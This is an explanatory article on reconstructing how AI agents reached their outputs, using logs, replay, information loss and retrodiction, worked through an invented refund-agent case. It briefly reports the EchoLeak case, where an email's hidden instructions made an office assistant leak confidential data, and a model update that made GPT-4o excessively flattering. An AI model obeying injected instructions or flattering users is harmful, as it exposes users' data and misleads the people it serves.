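# Reconstructing how an AI system reached its output from logs, replay and counterfactuals

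## States, logs and three questions about a past decision

Reconstructing an AI decision means working out afterwards how a system arrived at a particular output or action. Developers do it when a product goes wrong, investigators do it when someone is harmed, and a customer who has lost money may demand it. These systems are now mostly language models, which generate text a small piece at a time, and agents, which are programs that let a language model search documents, look up records and take actions. They usually leave a record of what they did, but it often lacks something that helped determine the outcome. Even a complete record leaves some questions about the decision unanswered.

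The idea of answering such questions by re-running the system predates today's agents. In *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) wrote that explaining a decision means identifying which properties of the input were responsible for it and answering what-if questions about it. They said this relies partly on the ability to "record and faithfully replay" the computation. In their example, a video security system raises a false alarm, and an engineer masks regions of the picture and re-runs the system to find which region triggered it. This method suits a detector with one input and one answer better than it suits an agent, which takes many steps, may draw random numbers at each step, and alters the databases and files it later reads.

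### From scores to a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Its input is the context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents that the software has added, and the tokens that the model has already generated in its current reply. From the context the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

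$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, gives a worked example of a shop's support agent with a toy vocabulary of four options. "Look up the order" scores 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. At a temperature of 1, these scores give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "look up the order" to 0.869, and doubling the temperature lowers it to 0.453.

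A component called the decoder then picks one token. A greedy decoder always picks the most probable token, which here is the order lookup. A sampling decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. The lookup's range is 0 to 0.637 and escalation's is 0.637 to 0.839, so with the same scores, a draw of 0.30 produces a lookup and a draw of 0.70 produces an escalation. These random numbers are the sampling noise. Two further settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw.

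The software appends the chosen token to the context and runs the whole calculation again, so one different token changes the input to every later step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible twenty-token continuations.

An algorithm called a pseudo-random number generator produces the random-looking draws from a starting value called the seed. Two copies of a model given the same context, settings and seed will generate the same text, as long as they also compute the same probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads the small model GPT-2 twice on an ordinary processor, gives both copies the same seed and checks that their tokens match. On a provider's shared servers, the probabilities can differ between runs because the model's scores may shift slightly depending on which other requests the machine is processing in the same batch.

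### The agent loop

An agent puts this generator inside a loop. Hydari and Iqbal write the agent's state at the start of round $r$ as

$$S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, \mathsf{Tools}_r, E_r)$$

Here $G$ is the user's goal, $C_r$ the conversation so far, $M_r$ the agent's memory and any retrieved documents, $\mathsf{Tools}_r$ the tools on offer, and $E_r$ the surroundings, such as files, databases and the clock. The software assembles a context out of this state and calls the model, which returns a sequence of tokens $Y_r$. The software parses the sequence into an action, $A_r = \text{Parse}(Y_r)$, which might be a database query or a message to the customer. The surroundings return an observation, $O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r)$, which depends on the action and on the condition they are in at that moment. Then the software updates the state and the next round begins:

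$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

A different draw may change only the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it can change which tool the software calls, and everything that follows builds on the result.

The model's output can correctly be described as either random or determined, depending on what is held fixed. Before the random numbers are fixed, it is one draw among many possible ones, which Hydari and Iqbal write as $Y_r \sim D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r))$, where $P_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $D_\lambda$ is the decoder with settings $\lambda$. Once the random number generator's internal state $R_r$ and the numerical environment are also fixed, the output is determined: $Y_r = D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r), R_r)$. Someone without $R_r$ can work out at most how likely each output was, not which one this run had to produce.

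From here on, a run is one execution of a system, from its first input to its last output or action. The state is everything that, together with later inputs, determines what the system does next. This definition is broader than the tuple $S_r$ because it includes the weights, the decoder settings and $R_r$, which also help determine the next token but which Hydari and Iqbal give separate symbols. A log is a record of a run and may hold inputs, outputs, tool results, settings and seeds. Replay means running the system forward again from a recorded starting point with recorded inputs. A log need not contain every state, because if it holds the starting point and all later inputs, replay can in principle regenerate the states in between.

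### A refund request on day 28

In an invented case, a customer asks a shop for a refund 28 days after buying something. The shop's current policy allows 30 days, but its document store also holds an outdated policy that allowed 14. The shop's AI support agent searches the documents and retrieves the outdated policy. It then looks up the order, finds the purchase date, and escalates the case to a human. By the time a member of staff opens the case, the 30 days have passed, and the customer has no refund.

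A second run might have gone differently for several reasons. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by the layer at which they enter, and most of their layers have a counterpart here. In decoding, another draw might have produced a refund instead of an escalation. In model computation and serving, the provider might have switched to a new version of the model, which would have changed the scores. In context construction, the search might have returned the current policy, so the model would have been given a different question. In parsing and orchestration, a badly formed tool call might have led to a retry, or a timeout to a fallback path. The tools and the environment might have returned different results, for instance if somebody had corrected the order record in the meantime. The outermost layer, the business consequence, combines the effects of the others. For example, an escalation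 does the customer no harm if staff clear the queue within a day.

A seed controls only the first of these layers. It cannot stop a database row from changing or make a search engine rank documents as it did last month. Each layer needs to be handled separately, for example by saving a copy of the context or recording tool results.

### What a log of the refund run holds

How much of this ends up in a log depends on choices made before the run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, gives a fair idea of a typical log. In a copy from April 2026, still marked as under development, the default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are sensitive and often large, so a developer has to opt in to recording them. The convention applies to the refund run as follows.

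| Part of the run | Status in the convention | What it would tell the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | Expected if available | Whether another version answered |
| Temperature, top-k, top-p | Recommended | The settings in the request |
| Seed | Only if the request included one | The start of the random stream |
| Token counts, reason for stopping | Recommended | The length of prompt and reply |
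| Tool name | Recommended | An order lookup, then an escalation |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | The purchase date, any ground given for escalating |
| Instructions, messages, model output | Opt-in | The policy text as the model received it |
| Retrieved documents | Opt-in, at least an identifier and a relevance score | Which file the search returned |
| Scores, probabilities, random draws | No field | How near the agent came to a refund |
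| Full contents of the policy store and the staff queue | No field | What else the search could have found, how long the wait was |

The default log shows that the agent looked up an order and escalated a case, and how many tokens this took. It contains nothing about a 14-day policy. If the shop opts in to logging retrieved documents, the log may gain only an identifier. That identifier leads to the wrong text if someone on staff has since replaced the file under the same name, so the shop needs to log the messages themselves.

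Recorded settings can also mislead readers. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. If the log of a request to that model showed a temperature of 0, a reader could conclude that the decoder was greedy, even though the setting had no effect.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, an auditing framework that keeps a much fuller log. It saves the complete context before each model call, the request as sent to the provider, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and workspace files. Since a model name may not correspond to a stable model, TRACE records both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported. With such a log, the shop could find the 14-day policy at the point where it entered the context. But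 a log kept by the caller doesn't include the computation between the request and the reply, which happens on the provider's machines.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want besides the inputs and outputs, including the exact model and system version, the temperature and random seeds, access to the model itself, and the condition of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. The condition of the tools matters because a replay against a database that has since changed doesn't reproduce the original conditions. Ezell and colleagues also report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If a customer complains six weeks after the escalation, the shop's own log may be the only record left.

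### What happened, what made the difference, and why

People who read a log tend to conflate three questions: what happened in the run, what made the difference to its outcome, and why the system acted as it did. A complete and correct answer to one can still leave the others unanswered.

The question of what happened concerns the actual events, including which policy the search returned, what the agent sent to which tool, and in what order. A good log can answer it, though doing so takes more work than one might expect. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions come partly from the task, partly from the surrounding software and partly from the model's provider, so reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can be hard.

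Asking what made the difference means asking about runs that did not take place, such as whether the customer would have had a refund if the search had returned the 30-day policy. A complete log of the refund run is equally consistent with the old policy having led to the escalation, with the agent escalating most refund requests whatever policy it reads, and with an unlucky random draw having decided a close case. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to change one thing and run the agent again, and even then they need to be careful about what they infer about the original run.

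Kirgis and colleagues' working rule is to avoid causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Their case study shows why this is a better guide than their broader statement that only logs reveal how and why an agent achieved a result. They examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer under a written policy. Using language models as judges and then checking by hand, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, nine of them inconsistencies with the policy. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks on which an agent would succeed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. So a failure that looks like the agent's may well come from the task. But they did not repair the faulty tasks and rerun them, so the figures do not show that a given agent would have passed a corrected version of a given task.

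Knowing how a policy text affects the agent also does not establish which text it read in a particular case. Suppose the shop runs its agent a hundred times with each policy and finds that the 14-day text leads to far more escalations. The shop then knows that the policy text matters in general, but if its log holds only the name of a file that someone has since overwritten, it still does not know which text the agent read on day 28.

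To explain why the agent acted as it did, we need to know how the old policy led to the escalation inside the system. If swapping the policies changes the outcome every time, at least two explanations are still possible. The agent may have compared 28 days with 14, treated the request as late, and escalated it because late requests go to staff. Or the old document may have contained a sentence sending every dispute to a supervisor, and the number of days played no part. The shop would have to fix different things in each case. Knowing why the agent escalated the request also doesn't establish what made the difference to the outcome. The agent may have escalated because it took the request to be late, while another rule, such as one requiring staff to approve all large refunds, would have sent the case to the same queue anyway.

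Logs are weakest on this question. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs generally contain plenty of operational detail, but fewer logging systems record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. They attribute this to software being able to observe tool calls directly, whereas someone has to arrange for reasoning to be exposed. Even when a log includes written reasoning, that reasoning may not be what actually produced the action.

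In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories describe what happened but leave out the information needed to pinpoint how and why the assistant complied, and they would want to see the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the record of changes to Copilot's defences.

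Developers can have this difficulty too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with its own training records and full access to the model, the company offered only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

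## Why a rule that fixes the future can leave the past open

If someone at the shop saves the 30-day policy over the 14-day one, under the same file name, anyone who knows what they saved can say exactly what the file will contain. But the file would contain the same text whatever had been there before, so nobody can work out from it which policy the agent read on day 28. This problem arises even when every step is deterministic, with no sampling noise, and the investigator knows the rule perfectly.

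### Determinism in two directions

A system is forward deterministic if its present state and its rule allow exactly one future, and backward deterministic if they allow exactly one past. Determinism usually means the forward kind, but physicists have often assumed both. In 1820 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature at one instant, and assumed it could compute the past as well as the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes that a wide class of physical theories, if they are deterministic at all, are deterministic in both directions.

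Laws that fix the future also fix the past if they are time-reversal invariant, as Earman (2006) explains in *Aspects of Determinism in Modern Physics*. Laws have this symmetry if every history that obeys them also obeys them when played backwards. For moving particles, playing a history backwards means visiting the same positions in the opposite order with every momentum flipped. If two histories under forward deterministic laws with this symmetry are in the same state at noon, their reversed versions also obey the laws and share a state at noon, so they agree from then on. Whatever follows noon in a reversed history came before noon in the original, so the two original histories had the same past. Earman adds that all the plausible candidates for fundamental laws have this symmetry, except those for the weak interactions of elementary particles, and that physicists therefore often ignore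 the distinction between forward and backward determinism.

Without the symmetry, the two kinds of determinism can come apart. One of Earman's examples is an equation in which a quantity changes at a rate that depends on its own value one unit of time earlier:

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(t)\,x(t-1)$$

The function $f$ is zero except between times 0 and 1, and its integral over that interval is −1. Before time 0 the rate of change is zero, so $x$ stays at some constant $c$. Between 0 and 1 the rate of change is $f$ times an earlier value of $x$, which is $c$, so $x$ changes by $-c$ and reaches zero. It stays there because $f$ is zero from then on. Every value of $c$ leads to the same future, so an observer who sees $x$ only after time 1 can't tell what $c$ was.

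A rule is injective if it never sends two different states to the same state. A state's preimages are the earlier states that the rule turns into it, so when a rule is not injective, some states have more than one preimage. Computers apply such rules constantly. Overwriting a file is one example. Another is a language model's decoder, which picks the same token for many different lists of scores, even if the network that computes those scores is injective.

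### A machine that halves its state

Suppose a machine has sixteen states, numbered 0 to 15, and at each step it halves its state and rounds down, so $f(s) = \lfloor s/2 \rfloor$. If it starts at 5, it goes to 2, then 1, then 0. The machine is forward deterministic, so anyone who knows its present state can predict every later one. But the present state isn't enough to work out the previous one, since a machine now in state 2 could have come from either 4 or 5.

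| Steps taken | State | Starting states that lead there | Bits needed to pick out the start | Remainder dropped in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 2 | 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 to 7 | 3 | 1 |

The machine started at 5, which is 0101 in binary, and each step deletes the last digit and moves the others one place to the right. After three steps it is at 0, where it would also be if it had started at any other whole number from 0 to 7. Identifying one of eight equally likely starting states takes three bits, and the machine no longer holds them.

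The deleted digits are the remainders of the divisions. Halving 5 leaves a remainder of 1, halving 2 leaves 0, and halving 1 leaves 1. If someone logs these remainders as the machine runs, they can reverse each step by doubling the state and adding the remainder. Working back from 0 then recovers the whole path: $2 \times 0 + 1 = 1$, $2 \times 1 + 0 = 2$, and $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. If the middle remainder were missing from the log, the start could have been 5 or 7.

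The general measure of the loss is the conditional entropy of the past state $X$ given the present state $Y$:

$$H(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y) \sum_x p(x \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x \mid y)}$$

The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average number of further bits that someone who knows the present state $Y$ needs in order to identify the past state $X$. Under a deterministic rule, the past state fixes the present one, so specifying both takes no more bits than specifying the past state alone, and $H(X \mid Y) = H(X) - H(Y)$. If all sixteen starting states are equally likely, the starting state has an entropy of 4 bits. After three steps the machine is at 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is 1 bit of entropy, so it has lost 3 bits. A fourth step sends everything to 0 and loses the last bit.

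*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that this difference is never negative for a deterministic step, which can destroy information but can't create it. *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011) shows that the drop in Shannon entropy is the only measure of loss, up to the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. The losses of successive steps must add up, as 1 + 1 + 1 does here. If a coin toss decides which of two processes runs, the overall loss must be the weighted average of their losses. Finally, a small change in the probabilities must not make the loss jump.

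In the formula, the loss also depends on what people know about the start, not only on the rule. If the machine always starts at 5, $H(X)$ is zero, and an observer who knows this loses nothing however long it runs. Information from a log $L$ counts in the same way, and the loss becomes $H(X \mid Y, L)$. The full list of remainders reduces it from 3 bits to 0.

### Landauer's erasures and Bennett's tape

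The remainders are a small example of what Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, called logical irreversibility. A device is logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely define its inputs. An AND gate is irreversible in this sense because it gives 0 for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. So is the command RESTORE TO ONE, which leaves a bit at 1 whatever it was before. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer argued that useful computers need such steps.

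Landauer knew that a device could avoid the loss by keeping part of its input. One of his examples takes three bits, $p$, $q$ and $r$. It leaves $p$ and $q$ alone, and replaces $r$ with "$p$ AND $q$" if $r$ is 0, or with the opposite if $r$ is 1. If $r$ starts at 0, the device computes AND, and no two inputs give the same output. But every AND in a long program would need its own fresh zero and would leave extra bits behind. Setting all those bits to zero before the program starts is itself an erasure. Landauer concluded that such a machine would not be a useful computer in the ordinary sense.

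Twelve years later his colleague Charles Bennett found a way round this. An ordinary computer, wrote Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, throws away information about its history and so ends up in a state "whose immediate predecessor is ambiguous". Bennett gave the machine an extra tape, blank at the start, and had it record each operation in enough detail that the present state and the last record together determine the previous state. The computation then has three stages:

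1. The machine runs forward, writing its history on the extra tape as it goes.
2. It copies the output onto a separate tape.
3. It runs the first stage backwards, which uses up the history record by record and leaves the tape blank.

For the halving machine, the first stage takes 5 to 0 and writes the remainders 1, 0, 1. The second copies the 0. The third works back up to 5 and clears the remainders. At the end the machine holds the input 5, the output 0 and no history. The procedure takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary computation, and a computation of a million steps needs room for a million records until they are cleared. Bennett showed how to reduce this storage by splitting a long computation into segments.

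We can discard the history because we still have the input, 5, and running the rule forward from it reproduces every state in between. So we can preserve a deterministic machine's past either by saving what each step discards or by saving the starting state and any later inputs, then replaying the run.

Besides overwriting data, Bennett lists one other kind of irreversible operation, which occurs when several parts of a program jump to the same instruction. The program's position then no longer shows which part it came from. For example, the refund agent could have reached the staff queue because it judged the request late or because a timeout triggered a fallback. If both routes create the same queue entry, the entry can't show which one the agent took.

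### Many pasts, no past, or almost exactly one

The halving machine can lose at most four bits, because its state never holds more than that. Other systems never run out. The logistic map, a standard example in chaos theory, acts on numbers between 0 and 1 by the rule $f(x) = 4x(1-x)$. Solving it for $x$ gives two answers:

$$x = 0.5 \pm \sqrt{0.25 - y/4}$$

Every value $y$ below 1 therefore has two preimages, each of which typically has two of its own, so $n$ backward steps typically give $2^n$ candidates. In *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems*, Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues (2025) work through three steps from 0.35, which goes to 0.91, then 0.3276, then 0.88111296. One step back from the last value, the formula gives 0.3276 and 0.6724. Two more steps back, there are eight candidates, approximately 0.023, 0.057, 0.269, 0.35, 0.65, 0.731, 0.943 and 0.977. The true start is among them, but the final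 value can't show which one it is. After fifteen steps, there are 32,768 candidates.

A state can also have no predecessor. In the halving machine, no state leads to 8 or anything above it, because a predecessor of 8 would have to be 16 or 17. If the machine is at 11, it must have just started. Whenever two states merge into the same successor, some state must have no predecessor, because there are sixteen states and each has only one successor.

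The same connection holds, less obviously, in Conway's Game of Life, which is played on an infinite square grid where each cell is live or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and all other cells are dead. A five-by-five block of dead cells and the same block with one live cell in the middle have identical futures, because the lone cell dies without bringing any neighbour to life. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved in the early 1960s that a rule on such a grid merges finite patterns in this way if and only if some patterns have no predecessor. A state of the whole grid with no predecessor is called a Garden of Eden, and a finite pattern that can't arise from anything is called an orphan. Roger Banks found the first orphans in Life in 1971.

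John Conway, who invented the game, then asked whether a configuration could have a predecessor one step back but none two steps back, and in 1972 he offered \$50 for the answer. A member of an online forum found one in 2016. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, proved that for every number $n$, there is a configuration that has a predecessor $n$ steps back but none $n+1$ steps back. Such a configuration can occur only within the first $n$ steps of a run, so their example for $n = 28$ must belong to a run that began at most 28 steps earlier.

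Salo and Törmä also found patterns whose past is almost completely fixed. Conway had asked for a stable configuration whose only predecessor is itself, ignoring debris some distance away. Salo and Törmä found a repeating six-by-six pattern, which they named *kynnös* (Finnish for something tilled), that has only itself as a predecessor when it fills the whole grid. It contains a finite patch that can't arise from anything else, whatever surrounds it. If the patch is there now, it was there one step ago, and by the same argument it was there at the beginning. The cells around the patch may have had many pasts, and it remains open whether a stable configuration exists in which every live cell is fixed in this way. A rule that merges some states can therefore still fix part of the past, depending on the state being traced back.

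Even when a preimage exists, finding it can be hard. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) proves that deciding whether a given configuration with finitely many live cells has a preimage one step back is NP-complete. A proposed preimage is easy to check by running Life forward one step, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems.

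Salo and Törmä's proof builds logic circuits out of Life patterns. A two-cell-thick line of live cells serves as a wire. Its predecessors include three repeating patterns that differ only in their position along the wire, and they use two of these positions to represent 0 and 1. Other patterns act as gates, bends and crossings. They searched for these patterns by computer and checked them with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints. Finding a predecessor of the assembled pattern is then equivalent to finding inputs that satisfy the circuit, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

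No algorithm can decide, for every pattern that repeats across the infinite grid, whether it has a predecessor. One such pattern, with a repeating block of 6,210 by 37,800 cells, has predecessors, but none of them repeats.

These results concern the worst cases. Salo and Törmä remark that SAT solvers handled Life's backward steps so well in practice that the experience was humbling. But recovering an earlier state faces two separate obstacles. A state may have more than one preimage, in which case more computing power can help list the candidates but can't identify which one occurred. Or the preimages may be hard to find, even if there is only one. A log made during the run avoids both problems.

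### Choosing among the candidates

Without a log, what remains is retrodiction, which means inferring earlier states from later ones. The standard tool is Bayes' rule. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a past state $x$ before anyone looks at the present state $y$, then

$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

Under a deterministic rule, $P(y \mid x)$ is 1 if the past state $x$ leads to the present state $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Observing $y$ therefore rules out every past state except the preimages of $y$. The relative probabilities of those preimages don't change, so only the prior, $P(x)$, distinguishes between them.

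Suppose the operator starts the halving machine at 5 half of the time and otherwise picks one of the other fifteen states at random. After three steps the machine is at 0. The eight starting states that could have led there had prior probabilities of 1/2 for 5 and 1/30 for each of the other seven, so the probability that the machine started at 5 is now 15/22, or about 68%. An investigator who applied the rule just as correctly but wrongly assumed that all starting states were equally likely would put it at 12.5%.

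Knowledge of how the start came about is thus worth a great deal, but often there is none. Dingle and colleagues tested whether general principles can take its place. Their main one is simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a number is the length of the shortest program that prints it. After $n$ steps there are about $2^n$ candidates, and most members of so large a set need about $n$ bits to describe. If the true start $x_0$ has some fixed complexity $K(x_0)$, fewer than about $2^{K(x_0)}$ candidates can be simpler, and their share of the whole,

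$$\frac{2^{K(x_0)}}{2^n},$$

shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. So if an investigator ranks the candidates from simplest to most complex, the true start should eventually be near the top.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Dingle and colleagues estimated it from the candidates' decimal digits. They also tried ranking candidates by density, with the most isolated first, reasoning that an outlier is easy to describe. They tested both rankings on four maps, for 1 to 15 steps. The logistic, tent and Bernoulli maps act on numbers between 0 and 1. The tent map doubles numbers up to 0.5 and maps larger ones to $2 - 2x$. The Bernoulli map doubles a number and drops the whole part. It resembles the halving machine, except that it deletes binary digits from the front. The fourth, the Julia map, squares a complex number and adds a constant. For the simplicity ranking on the first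 three maps, they used 100 starting values with one or two decimal places.

| Map | Ranking by simplicity | Ranking by density |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | True start ranked near the top | Saved a few bits, mostly for starts near 0.5 |
| Tent | Ranked near the top, after some early competition from simpler candidates | Saved nothing |
| Bernoulli | Ranked near the top | Saved nothing |
| Julia | Ranked first in nearly all of 256 problems | Saved many bits on average beyond five steps, but failed for some starts |

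The simplicity results look strong largely because of the starting values chosen. Dingle and colleagues point out that the method's success on the logistic map was somewhat trivial, because the true start was a number like 0.35 and the other candidates were irrational numbers, whose digits never end. The tent and Bernoulli maps are fairer tests because the other candidates can also have short expansions. On the Bernoulli map, the researchers tried starting values with 4, 6, 8 and 10 decimal places, and the method needed more steps before it helped as the number of places increased. It would not help at all with a starting value that has no short description, and almost all real numbers are of this kind. The method also requires the exact final value, which rules out most physical measurements.

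The density ranking failed on the tent and Bernoulli maps because their candidates are spread evenly, so none stands out. On the logistic map the candidates crowd towards 0 and 1, so a start is easy to spot near the middle but not near either end.

Simplicity is a prior like any other, and it works when the process that produced the start favours simple values. Dingle and colleagues describe a case where no prior could help, in which someone lists the final value's preimages and picks the "start" from them at random. An investigator who chooses the simplest story that fits an agent's last action assumes that the real run was simple too, but the last action gives no evidence for that.

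### Beliefs about an environment's past

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) is the most direct treatment of retrodiction for AI agents. It studies world models, which are simulated environments where developers can test an agent before releasing it. A world model has a hidden state. At each step it takes in the agent's action, returns an outcome, and moves to a new state, possibly at random. If a test ends badly, the developers would like to run the environment backwards to find where things started to go wrong.

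Rosas and colleagues prove exactly when this is possible. A world model can run in reverse, and still produce the same relationship between actions and outcomes, if and only if

$$p(s_\tau \mid s_{\tau+1}, a_{0:T}) = p(s_\tau \mid s_{\tau+1}, a_\tau)$$

for every step $\tau$ up to $T$. In words, once we know the next state and the action that led to it, the rest of the agent's actions must give no further information about the previous state. This is easy to violate. Imagine a lamp that an agent can switch on or off. The lamp is off now, and the last action was "switch off". It may have been on or off before that, and the action before last settles which. The condition fails, so the lamp's model can't run in reverse one step at a time.

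Reversibility in this sense is weaker than backward determinism. Models without actions always meet the condition, including the halving machine. Run in reverse from 0, the machine would go to 0 or 1 with the right probabilities, but this would not show which one came before 0 in a particular run.

When a model can't run in reverse, it is still possible to compute beliefs about its past, meaning a probability for each earlier state given the recorded actions and outcomes. Rosas and colleagues prove a formula for this. They put the prior probabilities of the starting states on the diagonal of a matrix $\rho_0$, multiply it by a transition matrix for each recorded step, and rescale the result so that its entries add up to 1:

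$$\rho = \frac{T\rho_0}{\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}\, T\rho_0\, \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T$ is the product of the transition matrices and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Each entry of $\rho$ is the joint probability of one present state (the row) and one starting state (the column). Summing each row gives beliefs about the present, and summing each column gives beliefs about the start.

Suppose the halving machine outputs its remainder at each step, and the record is 1, 0, 1. Of the sixteen possible starts, only 5, which ends at 0, and 13, which ends at 1, fit this record. If all sixteen were equally likely, the matrix has two non-zero entries of one half each, so the start is equally likely to be 5 or 13. Learning that the machine is now at 0 leaves only 5, so recovering the path requires both the remainders and the final state.

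Someone who updates their beliefs about the present state after each step can use those beliefs as a world model in their own right, and it will reproduce the original relationship between actions and outcomes. Rosas and colleagues show that beliefs about the past may not have this property. Developers can use them to work out which starting conditions probably led to a bad result, but can't count on them to generate new tests. Beliefs about the past are also only as accurate as the prior and the transition probabilities used to compute them.

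### Where the lost bits go

One objection is that a computer is a physical object, so if the laws of physics are backward deterministic, its past can't really be open. Earman notes that whether quantum mechanics has a deterministic basis is still in dispute, but we can grant the premise because Landauer did.

Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in a landscape with two hollows, the left for 0 and the right for 1. The operation RESTORE TO ONE has to bring the particle to the right-hand hollow, whichever one it starts in. Someone who knows that it is on the left can push it over the hump, brake it on the way down, and recover all the energy they put in. But a computer applies the same push whatever the bit is. Without friction, no such push can work, because the reverse process would start from a single condition, a particle at rest on the right, and end in two different places, which deterministic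 mechanics forbids. With friction, a strong, slow push to the right brings the particle to rest in the right-hand hollow wherever it began. Friction also passes energy to the surroundings, along with the information about where the particle started.

*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains how two of a computer's logical states can merge into one even though the computer, its power supply and its environment together obey reversible laws. A few of the computer's physical properties encode its logical state, and engineers design computers so that small disturbances elsewhere don't affect it. Reversible laws conserve total entropy when every physical detail is counted, so if the entropy of the logical state falls, the entropy of everything else must rise by at least as much. This rise usually takes the form of heat, at least $kT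 \ln 2$ for each bit, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit, or about $9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules for the halving machine's three bits, though real computers give off vastly more.

Some critics have denied that merging must dissipate energy. John Earman and John Norton described a device that follows one of two routines, depending on which side of a box a molecule is on. Each routine is reversible, and both end by returning to the same first instruction. Bennett replied that this return is itself the merger, because the first instruction now has two possible predecessors. Orly Shenker pointed out that a deterministic computation visits a single chain of states, so only one predecessor was possible for anyone who knows the start. Bennett accepts this, and it agrees with the entropy formula, which gives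 no loss when the start is known. But Shenker's point doesn't help an investigator who has only the final state and doesn't know the start.

So the information in the 14-day policy may well still exist physically after someone saves another file over it. To recover it from that physical state, the shop would need to know the exact condition of the disk, the power supply, the air in the server room and everything they have since affected, then compute all of it backwards. No log records any of that. A copy of the text made before the overwrite would have been enough. Making a copy doesn't destroy information, and Bennett (1982) identified erasing a record to make room for the next one as the irreversible step.

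## Which parts of a language model can be run backwards

On day 28 the shop's agent passed the 14-day policy to a language model, which computed long lists of numbers from it. Some systems store such numbers for reuse, so they may remain after the text is gone. Whether anyone could reconstruct the policy from them depends on which stage of the computation they come from.

### Different prompts, different hidden states

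Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its prompt into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and further calculations transform each vector separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model computes its scores for the next token from only the hidden state at the last position after the final layer.

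Several of these calculations can give the same output for different inputs. Normalisation, for example, typically subtracts the average from a vector's numbers, so adding 5 to every number doesn't change the result. Attention replaces many vectors with a weighted average. It was therefore natural to assume that a transformer loses part of its prompt.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost never does. Prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are only finitely many prompts up to any given length, and they occupy scattered points in the space of vectors. A calculation can merge a great many vectors without merging any two of those points. The theorem covers models in which each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, as in nearly all text generators. If developers start from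 random weights and train for any finite number $T$ of steps, then with probability one

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{r}(s;\theta_T) \neq \mathbf{r}(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts $s$ and $s'$ up to the model's maximum length. Here $\theta_T$ stands for the trained weights and $\mathbf{r}$ for the final hidden state at the last position.

The proof starts by fixing two prompts and treating the weights as the variable. The squared distance between the two final states is

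$$h(\theta) = \lVert \mathbf{r}(s;\theta) - \mathbf{r}(s';\theta) \rVert^2,$$

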